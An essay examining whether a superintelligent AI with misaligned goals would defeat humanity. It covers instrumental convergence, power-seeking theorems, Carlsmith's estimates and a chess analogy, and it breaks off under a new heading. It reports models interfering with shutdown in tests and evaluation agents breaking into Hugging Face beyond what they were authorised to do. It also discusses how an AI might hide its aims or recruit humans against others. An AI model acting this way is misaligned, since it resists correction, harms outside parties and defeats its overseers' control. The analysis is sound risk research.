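# Could an AI system that out-plans people and wants something different win a conflict with humanity?

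## What does the argument say, and how strong is it meant to be?

One of the oldest ideas in the debate about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) is that a system that plans better than people and pursues goals they do not share would win a conflict with them. Novelists and mathematicians put forward versions of this argument long before anyone could build such a system, and today it underlies much of the concern that AI might end human control over the future, or human life altogether. Some supporters hold that such a system might win, while others hold that it certainly would. Critics often dispute the step from better thinking to greater power.

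Set out in full, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent exists that plans better than people in every domain that matters.
2. Its goals differ from theirs.
3. Pursuing those goals brings it into competition with them.
4. In such a competition the better planner wins.
5. So people lose.

### The terms and the logic

An *agent* is a system that chooses actions based on the outcomes it expects from them. Carlsmith (2021) counts roughly the same systems as agents in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report he wrote at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy. AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, qualifies because it plans its moves with a model of the game, while thermostats and forest fires do not. But AlphaGo's model covers only the game. For premise 3, an agent also needs what Carlsmith calls strategic awareness, which is a model of the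 world good enough to show what gaining power over people would bring.

Premise 1 describes a *superintelligence*, a system that does better than the best people in practically every cognitive domain. This could mean outdoing each person individually, or outdoing thousands of people working together with their laboratories, armies and computers. A system can do the first without the second, and Carlsmith warns against inferring the second from the first. The opponent in premise 4 is humanity organized and equipped, so the argument needs something closer to the second.

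An agent has *misaligned* goals if its goals differ from those of the people affected, even if those goals include no hostility. Nuclear contamination, as Carlsmith observes, is hard to clean up but is not trying to spread. By contrast, a misaligned agent might well resist the people trying to stop it, simply because they stand between it and something else it wants. Instrumental convergence, the claim that very different final goals make the same means useful, is meant to explain why this would happen.

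Losing can mean several things. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term *decisive strategic advantage* for a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. This condition is demanding and depends on circumstances. According to *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a technology sufficient to dominate the world of the year 1000 might not suffice today. The conclusion above requires only *disempowerment*, which means humanity losing its ability to decide its own future, whether or not people are killed. This can happen without a single victor. Carlsmith notes that humans have disempowered chimpanzees even though no single person or institution rules the world.

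The argument is valid. The conclusion follows from premises 1, 3 and 4, and premise 2 gives a reason to believe premise 3. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject a premise, and premise 4 looks the most like a bare assertion. According to premise 4, *capability* (what a system can do in a task) leads to *power* (how far it can change the world around it). Supporters often compare this to chess, where the better player wins even though nobody can name the winning moves in advance.

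Carlsmith uses "more intelligent" to mean better at planning, learning, communicating, deducing and the like, and says outright that he does not mean better at achieving objectives. This makes premise 4 a factual claim that could be false. If intelligence meant the ability to achieve one's objectives, premise 4 would be true by definition. The doubt would then move to premise 1, because it is unclear how anyone could know before the conflict that a system was superior in that sense.

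Discussions of AI risk often treat four questions as one: whether anyone will build such a system, whether its goals would differ from people's, whether it would act against them, and whether it would win. The answer can be yes to some and no to others. A superintelligence with misaligned goals might do better by bargaining than by fighting, and a system that did fight might be too weak to get far. The discussion below takes the first two as given and covers the last two.

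### The first statements

In 1863 the English novelist Samuel Butler predicted that machines would one day hold "the real supremacy over the world", and proposed destroying all of them while there was time. *AI Risk & Opportunity* (Muehlhauser, 2012) begins its timeline of such ideas with Butler. The timeline also includes Alan Turing, a British mathematician and founder of computer science, who wrote in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and that people should at some stage expect them to take control. In this remark, Turing goes directly from superior thinking to control, without mentioning goals or a contest.

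In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960), a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, started from checkers programs that improved with practice and, after 10 to 20 hours of play, clearly beat their programmer. He drew two lessons. The first was that a machine may act so fast that people learn they should have switched it off only when it is too late. The second was about the purpose a machine is given. If a military trains a machine on war games whose rules for winning do not match what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins on points and sacrifices national survival. This example does not require the machine to be hostile, or even to be in a contest with its owners.

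The danger Wiener described does not require superintelligence either. It arises earlier, from fast machines with the wrong purpose. Wiener thought that for a long time there would be some level at which the brain did better than the machine, so he would have denied premise 1 for the machines he could foresee.

The British mathematician I. J. Good then described the machine that premise 1 requires, an "ultraintelligent machine" that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and an "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good added that the first such machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent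 Machine* (Good, 1965) begins with the claim that human survival depends on building one early. Five years later, in a passage that Muehlhauser reproduces, Good was warier. He doubted that being ready to cut the power would be enough, because the machine could gain influence over whoever held the switch, and he concluded that people had to watch its motivation.

The argument's best-known analogy comes from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). The fate of gorillas now depends more on humans than on gorillas, and Bostrom argues that the fate of humankind would likewise depend on what a superintelligent machine did. He grants that people have one advantage, which is that they move first. Carlsmith finds such comparisons "suggestive, but far from airtight", and his objections are good. Chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice, yet they have never controlled the fate of mice. A lone human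 without education would plausibly do worse than a chimpanzee in many environments, which suggests that accumulated culture and technology explain a large share of human dominance. And chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, whereas people have a say in how they build and train their machines.

The firmest and most recent version of the argument is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, published in September 2025 by Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, its president. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current techniques and understanding, "everyone, everywhere on Earth, will die". The sixth chapter, *We'd Lose*, covers the conflict. According to Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, they compare humanity to a cavalry regiment of 1825 under fire from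 a modern army. The reasons he lists are that a superintelligence could draw on science that people have yet to discover, think thousands of times faster than they do, store more in memory, and copy itself within minutes. The thesis is conditional, however. Adler points out in a review of the book that superintelligence will not kill anyone if progress stops short of it, and adds that Yudkowsky and Soares do not think alignment is impossible.

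Reviewers found much of this argument unproved. Kraus considers three questions open: how hard it is to give an AI system the right goals, whether a system with the wrong goals would overthrow humanity, and how the world will have changed before anyone builds a superintelligence. Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You* is harsher, saying that the argument uses thought experiments instead of evidence and defines intelligence in a way that already assumes the conclusion.

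### Could win, would probably win, would certainly win

These writers do not all defend the same claim. Premise 4 includes neither "always" nor "usually", and the strength of the argument depends on which word one adds.

A modest version of the argument holds that the better planner wins only sometimes, so people could lose. One believable route to defeat is enough to support that conclusion. Wiener's and Good's claims fit this version. Wiener wrote that machines which exceed their designers "may be both effective and dangerous", and Good made his conclusion conditional on the machine being docile. Holden Karnofsky's argument fits too, and it relies on the sheer number of AI systems rather than on superintelligence. When people could lose everything, this version may be enough to justify caution. Kraus, who doubts the stronger claims, still says that even a small chance of extinction is arguably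 too high.

In the middle version, the better planner usually wins. Turing's remark and Bostrom's gorilla comparison are closest to this version, though neither includes a number. Defending it requires some knowledge of how often better planning beats greater resources, and how large the gap in planning has to be. A few cases in which the weaker planner won are not strong evidence against it.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend the third version, that people would certainly lose, and those same few cases are a serious problem for it. The two have to show that no amount of human resources and no precaution would be enough. Yudkowsky once told a newspaper columnist that he had a 99.5 percent chance of being killed by AI, a figure that Kraus calls premature. A probability that high requires near certainty on all four questions, including whether anyone builds the system.

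The versions also differ in what losing would mean. For Yudkowsky and Soares, it means that everyone dies, while in other versions it means disempowerment, which some people could survive. An argument could show that disempowerment is likely without settling whether extinction is.

### Carlsmith's numbers

Carlsmith is one of the few people to have put a probability on each step. He estimated how likely it was that by 2070 AI systems would seek and gain so much power that the result is an existential catastrophe, by which he roughly means the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. The systems he has in mind can plan, have strategic awareness, and outperform the best people at some tasks that confer power, such as research, engineering, strategy and persuasion. Each probability in the table assumes that the premises above it are true, and the last column gives their running product.

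| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| 3. Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that look attractive to deploy anyway | 40% | 20.8% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
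| 5. This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

The first two rows concern whether anyone will build the systems, the third whether their goals would be right, the fourth whether they would act against people, and the fifth whether they would win. The sixth is a value judgment. Carlsmith rounds the result to 5% and would add a percentage point or two for routes to catastrophe that do not require all six premises.

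He treats these numbers as unstable. Low guesses for each premise give a total of about 1%, high guesses give about 40%, and his own central estimate varied between 1% and 10% with his mood. Splitting an argument into many steps can also lower the total, because people hesitate to give any single step a very high probability. To check for this, he reworked the argument with three premises, at 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%, though he admits that by then he was used to thinking in terms of the original six premises. In May 2022 he raised the total to more than 10%. He gave no new figures for the separate premises, so we can't tell whether he had become more worried about the conflict itself or about the steps that lead to it.

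The fifth row covers who would win, and his reasons for 40% include some that favor humans and some that favor the AI systems. A trillion dollars of damage is about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, which is far short of the end of human control. Disasters on that scale would probably lead to recalls, new laws and perhaps international bans, much as nuclear accidents led some countries to cut back on nuclear power. He says more than once that success for the AI systems is no "foregone conclusion". But he thinks a world that had let things get that bad would be in a dire position and might not regain control, especially if AI capabilities were rising fast or cautious developers kept falling behind reckless ones.

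If we grant the first three rows of Carlsmith's table, the chance that AI systems both act against people on a large scale and disempower them is 0.65 × 0.40, or 26%. Raising the fifth row from 40% to certainty increases the six-premise total only from 5% to about 13%. Most of the gap between Carlsmith's 2021 total and the near certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares therefore comes from the other rows, and much of it from questions about what people will build and how well they will control its goals.

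Carlsmith's 40% is also not an estimate of premise 4 in the original argument. The systems he considers only have to beat the best people at some important tasks, so they may not be superintelligent, and the people opposing them would probably have had earlier warnings and help from other AI systems. Someone could accept his figure and still expect a superintelligence to win almost every time.

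## Why would different goals bring an AI system into competition with people?

Two agents can have different goals and no reason to compete, like a stamp collector and a birdwatcher. So premise 3, that pursuing misaligned goals brings an AI system into competition with people, needs its own support. Most of that support comes from instrumental convergence.

### Why different goals might lead to the same means

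In *The basic AI drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still do harm. He said that sufficiently advanced systems will tend to improve themselves, protect their goals from modification and themselves from damage, and acquire resources. He called these tendencies "drives" and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted", so designers may be able to prevent them.

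*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) split the idea into two theses. The orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence can be combined with more or less any final goal, so an extremely intelligent system might want only to count the grains of sand on an island. The instrumental convergence thesis holds that some intermediate goals make success more likely across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them.

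If an agent's goal extends into the future, it can usually do more to advance that goal by continuing to operate, so it has a reason to stay in existence even if it places no value on its own survival. It also has a reason to acquire resources such as money, energy and computing power, which make most projects faster or more likely to succeed. It has a reason to avoid interference too, because people who can switch it off or rewrite its goals can prevent it from achieving its current ones. Bostrom thinks that for software, keeping the same goals matters even more than survival, since a copy with the same goals could carry on the work.

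An AI system could compete with people without being hostile to them. Bostrom dislikes the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People file tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other plans, and we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it. Holden Karnofsky makes a similar point in *Why Would AI "Aim" To Defeat Humanity?* by comparing an AI assistant to Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Deep Blue picks the moves that best fit a plan ending in checkmate. An assistant told to buy a great television at a great price picks its emails and web searches in the same way, and it might deceive the seller without any malice if that fits the plan best.

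An AI system with different goals would compete with people because they already hold most of what it could use and because they can interfere with it. In a passage that Gallow quotes in *Instrumental Divergence*, Bostrom imagines a system whose only goal is to calculate the decimals of π, and argues that it would often have a reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and to eliminate potential threats. People might be threats, and their bodies are physical resources. This does not settle whether the system would do better to fight people or to trade with them.

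### What the theorems prove

These arguments are informal. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019; final version 2021) gives a mathematical version of them. The paper models the world as a Markov decision process, with states, actions that move the agent between them, and a reward for each state. A discount rate, γ, sets how much weight the agent gives to later rewards. An agent with γ at 0 looks only one step ahead, while one with γ close to 1 plans very far ahead. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy earns the greatest possible discounted reward.

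Turner and colleagues define the power of a state *s* as how well an optimal agent could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions *R*:

POWER(*s*, γ) = (1 − γ)/γ × average over *R* of [*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\* is the maximum discounted reward that an agent starting in *s* could collect. Subtracting *R*(*s*) leaves out the reward for the current state, which the agent can't control. The factor (1 − γ)/γ keeps the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. An agent therefore has power, in this sense, if it could do well whatever it turned out to want. Money usually increases a person's power, and being locked in a cell reduces it.

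A small example shows where the tendency comes from. Suppose an agent chooses between a narrow action and a wide one. The narrow action leads to one final state, where the agent stays forever. The wide action leads to a junction, from which the agent can reach any one of three other final states. We draw the reward for every state independently from the same continuous distribution. A very far-sighted agent cares almost entirely about where it ends up, so it heads for whichever of the four final states has the highest reward. Each is equally likely to be the best, so the agent takes the wide action in 3 cases out of 4.

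With *n* final states behind the wide action, the share rises to *n*/(*n* + 1), or 99% if *n* is 99. The definition of power gives a matching result. If each reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the narrow action's final state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

This result depends heavily on the long planning horizon. If γ is 0, the agent compares only the narrow final state with the junction itself and takes each action half the time, no matter how many options lie beyond the junction.

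The result does not depend on drawing rewards at random. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 to the four final states. The highest reward is behind the narrow action in 6 of them and behind the wide one in 18. Turner and colleagues generalize this count to cases where the options behind one action include a copy of the options behind another, identical except for the labels on the states. They show that, under some conditions on how the states connect, at least as many rearrangements of any reward function favor the action with more options as favor the other. This is what they mean by "most reward functions", and the proof relies on the symmetry between the two sets of options.

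Shutdown fits this pattern because models often represent it as a single state that the agent can never leave. In Pac-Man, dying leads to a fixed "game over" screen, while staying alive leaves thousands of outcomes open. Most reward functions therefore favor not dying immediately, including ones unrelated to the game's score.

The claim that an AI system would take things from people is less well supported than the claim that it would avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents will tend to accumulate resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They write that they do not yet formally understand when seeking power in their sense disempowers others. Their theorems also cover optimal policies in finite models where the agent can see the full state, while learned policies in complicated environments are rarely optimal.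 Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), extends the theory to learned policies.

### Does counting goals tell us about trained systems?

Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers don't choose an AI system's goal at random and usually try to specify a good reward function. But they add that it may be hard to find one that gives no incentive for harmful power-seeking.

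Training could change the small case a great deal. Suppose the narrow action represents accepting shutdown, and training makes it more attractive, so that its reward is spread evenly between 0 and 2 while the rewards of the other three final states are still spread evenly between 0 and 1. Half the time, the reward for shutdown is above 1 and is therefore the highest. The other half of the time, each of the four rewards is equally likely to be the highest. The agent now accepts shutdown in 5 cases out of 8, up from 1 in 4. We can't learn from the count alone whether real training has this effect.

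The philosopher David Thorstad takes this objection further in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He considers a person who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbing at −100. If this person could also blackmail or murder her, many more rearrangements of his values would favor a crime, but he would hardly be more likely to commit one. We explain his behavior by his upbringing and capacity for moral learning, not by the number of crimes available. I think Thorstad is right that the theorems can't answer this, and that we need to look at which goals training produces.

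Karnofsky gives a reason to expect training to go wrong. If people reward an AI system when they judge its answers to be good, it could learn to answer honestly or to give whatever answer the judge will believe. Both strategies score equally well when the judge is right, but the second scores better when the judge is wrong, so training favors it. Errors can also come from how the task is defined. Thorstad describes an agent that was rewarded for minimizing the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes and learned to put a bucket over its head instead of watering them.

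But Thorstad argues that small errors like these are not enough. A system that places slightly too much value on people drinking green tea is misaligned, but nobody needs to fear it. The argument requires a system that cares far too little about whether it disempowers people, or wants something else so much that this outweighs its concern for them. He doubts that a system that understands morality well would turn out this way. He asked OpenAI's GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligence whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up its research. It refused on moral grounds.

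Right answers to moral questions in conversation are weak evidence of how a system would behave as an agent, because it can still do something else in the middle of a long task. They do count against the older picture of a superintelligence that follows one crude instruction because it can't understand what people meant. The remaining worry is that a system might understand what people mean and still have a different goal.

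### Do more options for the agent mean less power for people?

Even if an agent seeks power in Turner's sense, that may not harm people. For example, an agent that wants to save whales gains this kind of power when it becomes better able to save whales. Gallow notes that if we don't know what an agent wants, we have no reason to assume that its power and humanity's power are zero-sum. He adds that an agent that values options might even prefer to keep people around, since it could interact with them.

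Thorstad calls his second objection the Dreamland Problem. Suppose designers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states. Once inside, the agent can never leave the network, and in each state it does something like counting sheep. If the network is large enough, the same theorem implies that the agent will tend to go there. In the small case, if the narrow action gives access to nine such states, each with an independent reward as before, the agent takes that action in 9 cases out of 12.

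Thorstad thinks this leaves defenders of the theorem with two bad choices. They can accept that most agents would choose to settle in Dreamland, which would make the danger easy to solve. Or they can say that a sophisticated agent would treat all these states as much the same, which would mean that the number of states doesn't reliably predict its behavior.

A defender could reply that we should count only the differences an agent might care about, and that the outside world contains more of these than a computer counting sheep does. This seems plausible to me, but it is a judgment about the world and what agents are likely to want, and it no longer follows from the theorem.

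How much an AI agent competes with people depends on what resources it needs and who already has them. An agent that needs one ordinary computer for an hour takes almost nothing from anyone. An agent whose plans improve with every additional power station will eventually want power stations that people are using. Even an agent that needs few resources has a reason to act against its operators if they are likely to stop it.

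### Useful to have, or worth pursuing?

Gallow also points out that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that resources would be useful to an agent if it had them with the claim that the agent would be rational to pursue them. For example, being a billionaire might help Gallow achieve his goals, but he is unlikely to try to become one because it would take too much time and he might fail.

To test the claim about pursuit, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires we pick at random from all possible desires, and asks which choices Sia is more likely to make than chance would predict. He finds that Sia will be biased toward leaving less to chance, preserving its desires, and making choices that give it more choices later. He finds no bias toward survival, self-improvement, technology or resources as such. The biases he does find can be slight, because they only mean that Sia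 picks an act from *n* options with a probability above 1/*n*, which may be far below one half.

I suspect this seems to contradict what Turner and colleagues prove about shutdown largely because the two models count different things as outcomes. In the Pac-Man example, death leads to one state with one reward. Gallow assigns a value to each complete way the world could turn out, and after Sia stops running, the world can carry on in many ways that Sia might like or dislike. Critics can reply that Sia can't steer between those futures once it is off. They can also object that part of Gallow's analysis covers one-off decisions, in which there is no later time when resources could be useful.

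*The Veto Variable* (2026) avoids the problem of random desires by considering particular goals. If a goal requires the agent to keep operating for some period, shutting it down sooner makes the goal less likely to succeed. This holds whether or not there is a general bias across all possible desires. But the argument covers only goals of that kind, and it gives the agent one reason to stay on, which other goals might outweigh.

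Thorstad's main objection is about those other goals. He separates three increasingly strong claims: that power would help with many goals, that many agents would pursue some power, and that many agents would pursue so much power that success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third. Thorstad has plenty of uses for money, but he says he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) similarly argues that survival can serve one of an agent's goals without serving the whole set. Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, adds that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that existing accounts can support its frightening conclusions.

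Some people respond to Gallow that a superintelligence could get resources with little downside. Gallow answers that a downside is just something an agent doesn't want, so this response makes assumptions about Sia's desires. That's true, but an agent that plans better usually wastes less time and fails less often, whatever it wants. The downsides of pursuing resources should then shrink as capability rises, unless the agent objects to the pursuit itself.

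The bank example also depends on Thorstad having strong enough scruples. Only the drawbacks and risks to its own plans would restrain an agent with no concern for people, and a very capable agent might consider these small. Most of the disagreement is therefore about how much concern for people a trained system would have, which we can't learn from decision theory or the theorems.

### Would an agent keep its goals?

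Bostrom's list includes resisting changes to one's goals, which matters because people will want to correct a system that turns out to be misaligned. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Suppose an agent gives up a goal on Monday night and so does nothing toward it on Tuesday. By Tuesday the agent no longer has that goal, so they argue that it never fails to take a required means to a goal it has at the time.

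In an online discussion of *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, a critic replied with the example of Marian, who wants to paint a wall blue. The job takes two days, and she will lose the goal overnight unless she presses a button. On the first day she still wants a blue wall and knows she won't get one unless she presses the button. Pressing it serves a goal she has now, so if she decides not to press it, she makes her mistake then, before she loses the goal.

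This dispute depends partly on what we mean by a goal. An agent that judges the whole future by its present goal will press the button, but an agent that judges each day by the goal it has that day doesn't have to. However, a commenter in the same discussion noted that the second kind of agent has a reason to give itself goals that are extremely easy to satisfy.

Southan replied that the paper is meant to show only that instrumental rationality doesn't guarantee goal preservation by itself. He accepted as plausible that people might build systems that preserve their goals for other reasons. The objection leaves the rest of Bostrom's list mostly intact, because as long as an agent has a goal, resources and continued operation can help it achieve that goal. But if an agent really didn't mind people changing its goals, they could correct it before a conflict began, which would remove one of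 its main reasons to act against them.

### Goals that are easy to satisfy

Many goals can be completed. In the standard example, a robot has to survive to fetch the coffee. But as Ngo and colleagues observe in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022), survival helps the robot only until it has fetched the coffee. Gallow describes a version of Sia whose only goal is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible. It would be irrational for this Sia to hoard resources or develop new technology, because that would delay the milk.

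Suppose the agent in the small case has a modest goal. It accepts any final state with a reward of at least 0.2, on a scale from 0 to 1, and doesn't care about doing better. The narrow action's single final state is good enough 80% of the time, and the wide action offers at least one good enough state 99.2% of the time. In about 79% of cases both actions work, so the agent has no reason to prefer either. In about 20% of cases only the wide action works, and in under 1% only the narrow action does. Limited goals therefore remove most of the agent's reason to keep options open, but when it does have a reason to prefer one action, it usually prefers the one with more options.

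Bostrom argues in *Superintelligence* that an agent with a finite task may never be completely certain that it has finished. If it is maximizing the probability of success, it could keep acquiring resources to recheck its work. Designers could avoid this problem if they knew how to make a system stop once it was, say, 99% confident.

I find Karnofsky's reply, which is about what customers will want, more convincing. He expects companies to push AI systems to be more autonomous and ambitious, because a system that can build a hugely successful snack company is worth more than one that carries out the same routine every day. A competitor will then want an even more aggressive system. Ngo and colleagues likewise worry about broadly scoped goals, for which useful means extend over much larger scales and longer periods. Limiting AI systems' goals looks like a real way to reduce competition with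 people, but developers would have to give up some of what makes these systems valuable.

### Shutdown tests and the attack on Hugging Face

In May 2025, Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI behavior, reported how AI models respond when a shutdown would interrupt their work. Each model had to solve a series of simple math problems. Partway through, a message warned it that the computer would shut down if it went on to the next problem. The model had been instructed to allow this. OpenAI's o3 interfered with the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs despite this instruction, and in 79 of 100 runs without it. In a longer paper that September, *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025) found similar behavior in several other models, at rates of up to 97% in some conditions.

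Rajamanoharan and Nanda, two researchers at Google DeepMind, suspected that the instructions were ambiguous, because they asked the model to finish a task and to accept shutdown without making clear which came first. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they read the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote out during the test and found that it was trying to complete what it took to be its main task. When they told the model explicitly that allowing shutdown took priority, it stopped interfering, and so did OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini.

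This is good evidence against a general desire to survive, at least in those models. It doesn't fully explain Palisade's results, because in the September experiments clearer instructions reduced the interference but didn't eliminate it in every model. However, the stakes were tiny, and the researchers had set up the conflict between the task and the shutdown.

A much more serious case occurred from July 11 to 13, 2026, when AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On July 20, OpenAI found that a large group of its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). The agents were being tested on their hacking abilities, and nobody had authorized them to break into an outside company.

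METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published its own findings in August 2026 in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. About 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated from each other, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than stealing the answer keys.

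### A drive for resources, or an over-literal pursuit of the task?

According to METR, the agents were trying to find out how the evaluation would score them, not to build up resources for some distant purpose of their own. An outside company was an obstacle to getting that information. Similarly, the models that interfered in the shutdown tests mostly seem to have been trying to finish their math problems. Neither case is evidence that current AI systems want power or survival for their own sake.

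Bostrom's version of instrumental convergence predicts only that an agent will seek continued operation or access to other people's property when these help with whatever it is already trying to do. An AI model that disables a shutdown so that it can finish some arithmetic is a small example. So are agents that break into a company to learn about a test, even though they have no grievance against the company.

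The Hugging Face attack is still limited evidence for premise 3. The evaluation asked the agents to hack, so hacking beyond what it asked for is less surprising than it would be from a system doing someone's accounts. Whatever pressure the agents were under, about 500 of the 1,200 did not join the attack.

The difference between a drive and an over-literal pursuit of a task may not matter much to the people harmed. Hugging Face suffered a break-in either way. The difference matters more for predicting what happens next and preventing it. If a system interferes because it has misread its priorities, clearer instructions can help, as they did in the DeepMind experiments. If it wants something only for a short task, it has no use for it once the task is over. A system with an open-ended goal would have a reason to keep what it had gained and use it to get more, and clearer instructions would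 help only if it cared about following them.

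## What does the comparison with chess show?

Critics often ask supporters of premise 4, the claim that the better planner wins, how an AI system would defeat humanity. Many supporters reply that they don't know and don't need to. A beginner playing a chess champion can't say which moves will beat him, but he can be almost certain that he will lose.

### Predicting the result without the moves

Yudkowsky seems to have first made this point at length in *Belief in Intelligence*. He imagines the former world champion Garry Kasparov playing a lesser grandmaster called Mr. G, and says he is too weak a player to tell them apart by their moves. To guess either player's next move, he could only look for the best move he could find himself, so he would make the same guess for both. He concludes that believing in Kasparov's skill means predicting that the game will end in a position Kasparov has won.

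A beginner can't reliably predict Kasparov's moves, because anyone who could would be able to play them himself and be as good as Kasparov. That doesn't make Kasparov's moves random. If the beginner thought three moves equally likely and rolled a die to choose between them, he would play about as badly as he does without the die.

The same reasoning applies to machines and the people who build them. In 1952 the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics, asked in the title of an article whether a mechanical chess player could outplay its designer, and he thought it could. He argued that selecting good moves is much harder than producing possible ones, so a person might build a machine that selects better than he can. AlphaGo's "Move 37" later became a famous example. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) recounts that the move went against centuries of conventional wisdom about Go.

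The comparison answers a common objection by showing that people's inability to describe how a superintelligence would win is no evidence that it would lose. People facing a much better planner would be unable to describe its winning plan, but they would also be unable to describe one if none existed. The beginner can tell these two cases apart because he knows Kasparov's record over many games against strong opponents. No superintelligence has a record against humanity, so supporters of the comparison need some other reason to think that its skill would decide the result.

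### How much a rating gap predicts

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, which turn past results into a forecast. If *d* is the opponent's rating minus the player's own, then

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400))

A win counts as 1 and a draw as 1/2. A player rated 100 points lower than their opponent should score about 0.36 per game, and one rated 400 points lower about 0.09. Each further 400 points multiplies the odds against the weaker player by ten.

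*Just How Good Are Modern Chess Computers?*, an online post, gives the chess program Stockfish 17 a rating of 3640. The highest rating any human has reached is Magnus Carlsen's 2882. With a gap of 758 points, the Elo formula gives Carlsen an expected score of about 0.013 per game, or a little over one point in 100 games. Because top players often draw, he would be more likely to earn that point from two draws than from a win.

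This figure is inexact because Elo ratings compare players who have played each other or have opponents in common, but engines mostly play engines and people mostly play people. Adding 200 points to every engine's rating would not change the forecasts for games between engines. If current engine ratings were 200 points too high on the human scale, Carlsen's expected score would be about 0.039, three times as high. The ratings could also be too low, and the post suggests that 3640 may be an underestimate.

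Researchers can rate two groups of players on the same scale by arranging games between them. *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026) rated language models on the scale of the chess website Lichess by having each model play 32 games against eight engines, some of known strength. Queen, a model trained for chess, rated more than 600 points above Sol, a general-purpose frontier model, which gives Queen an expected score of 97.4% against Sol. A high chess rating is therefore weak evidence of general planning ability, and nobody has an equivalent scale for conflicts in the world.

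A rating also describes a single player, while premise 4 is about an organized and equipped humanity. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* describes a hypothetical match in which all the world's grandmasters work together and have a whole day for each move. Their opponent is AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess without studying human games. The paper's author would bet his life savings that AlphaZero would win 100 games before the grandmasters won one. That seems plausible, but nobody has run the experiment, and in a real conflict people would have AI systems of their own.

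### What makes the prediction safe in chess

A large rating gap settles a chess match so reliably because of several features of the game:

- Both players agree on what counts as winning.
- They start with equal forces.
- Both can see the whole board.
- The rules stay fixed.
- One player's gain is the other's loss.
- They can practice as much as they like.

A conflict between an AI system and people would lack most of these features. Some of the differences would help people and others would help the AI system.

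Both chess players win by checkmate, but the sides in a conflict between people and an AI system would define success differently, and the side with the more modest aim would benefit. If the system needed to control the whole world while people needed only to keep the ability to decide their own future, people could succeed with the equivalent of a draw. But if the system only had to keep running somewhere, and people had to find and remove every copy, the system would have the easier task.

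Unequal starting forces would help people at first, since they control the factories, armies and power stations. It's harder to say who would gain from hidden information. An AI system might conceal its aims until people could no longer respond, but it might also be unable to tell a real situation from a test people had set up to catch it. Hidden information also adds luck, which generally helps the weaker planner.

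Chess players have nothing to offer each other during a game, because whatever helps one hurts the other. An AI system and people, however, might both prefer dividing resources to a destructive fight. The option of a deal mostly helps whoever would have lost the fight. But humanity isn't a single player, so an AI system could offer some people a good deal in return for help against the rest, whereas a chess program can't recruit its opponent's pieces. People could try the same thing if there were several AI systems with different goals.

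The comparison with chess probably overstates the AI system's advantage most when it comes to practice. AlphaZero could play itself as often as its developers liked, at the exact game it would later play against others. An AI system can't fight humanity a million times and learn from its defeats. It could practice parts of the conflict, such as persuasion or programming, and simulate the rest, but the simulations would contain errors. People would also lack practice against a superintelligence, and if they lost badly enough the first time, they would have no chance to use what they had learned.

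### When a player can leave the game

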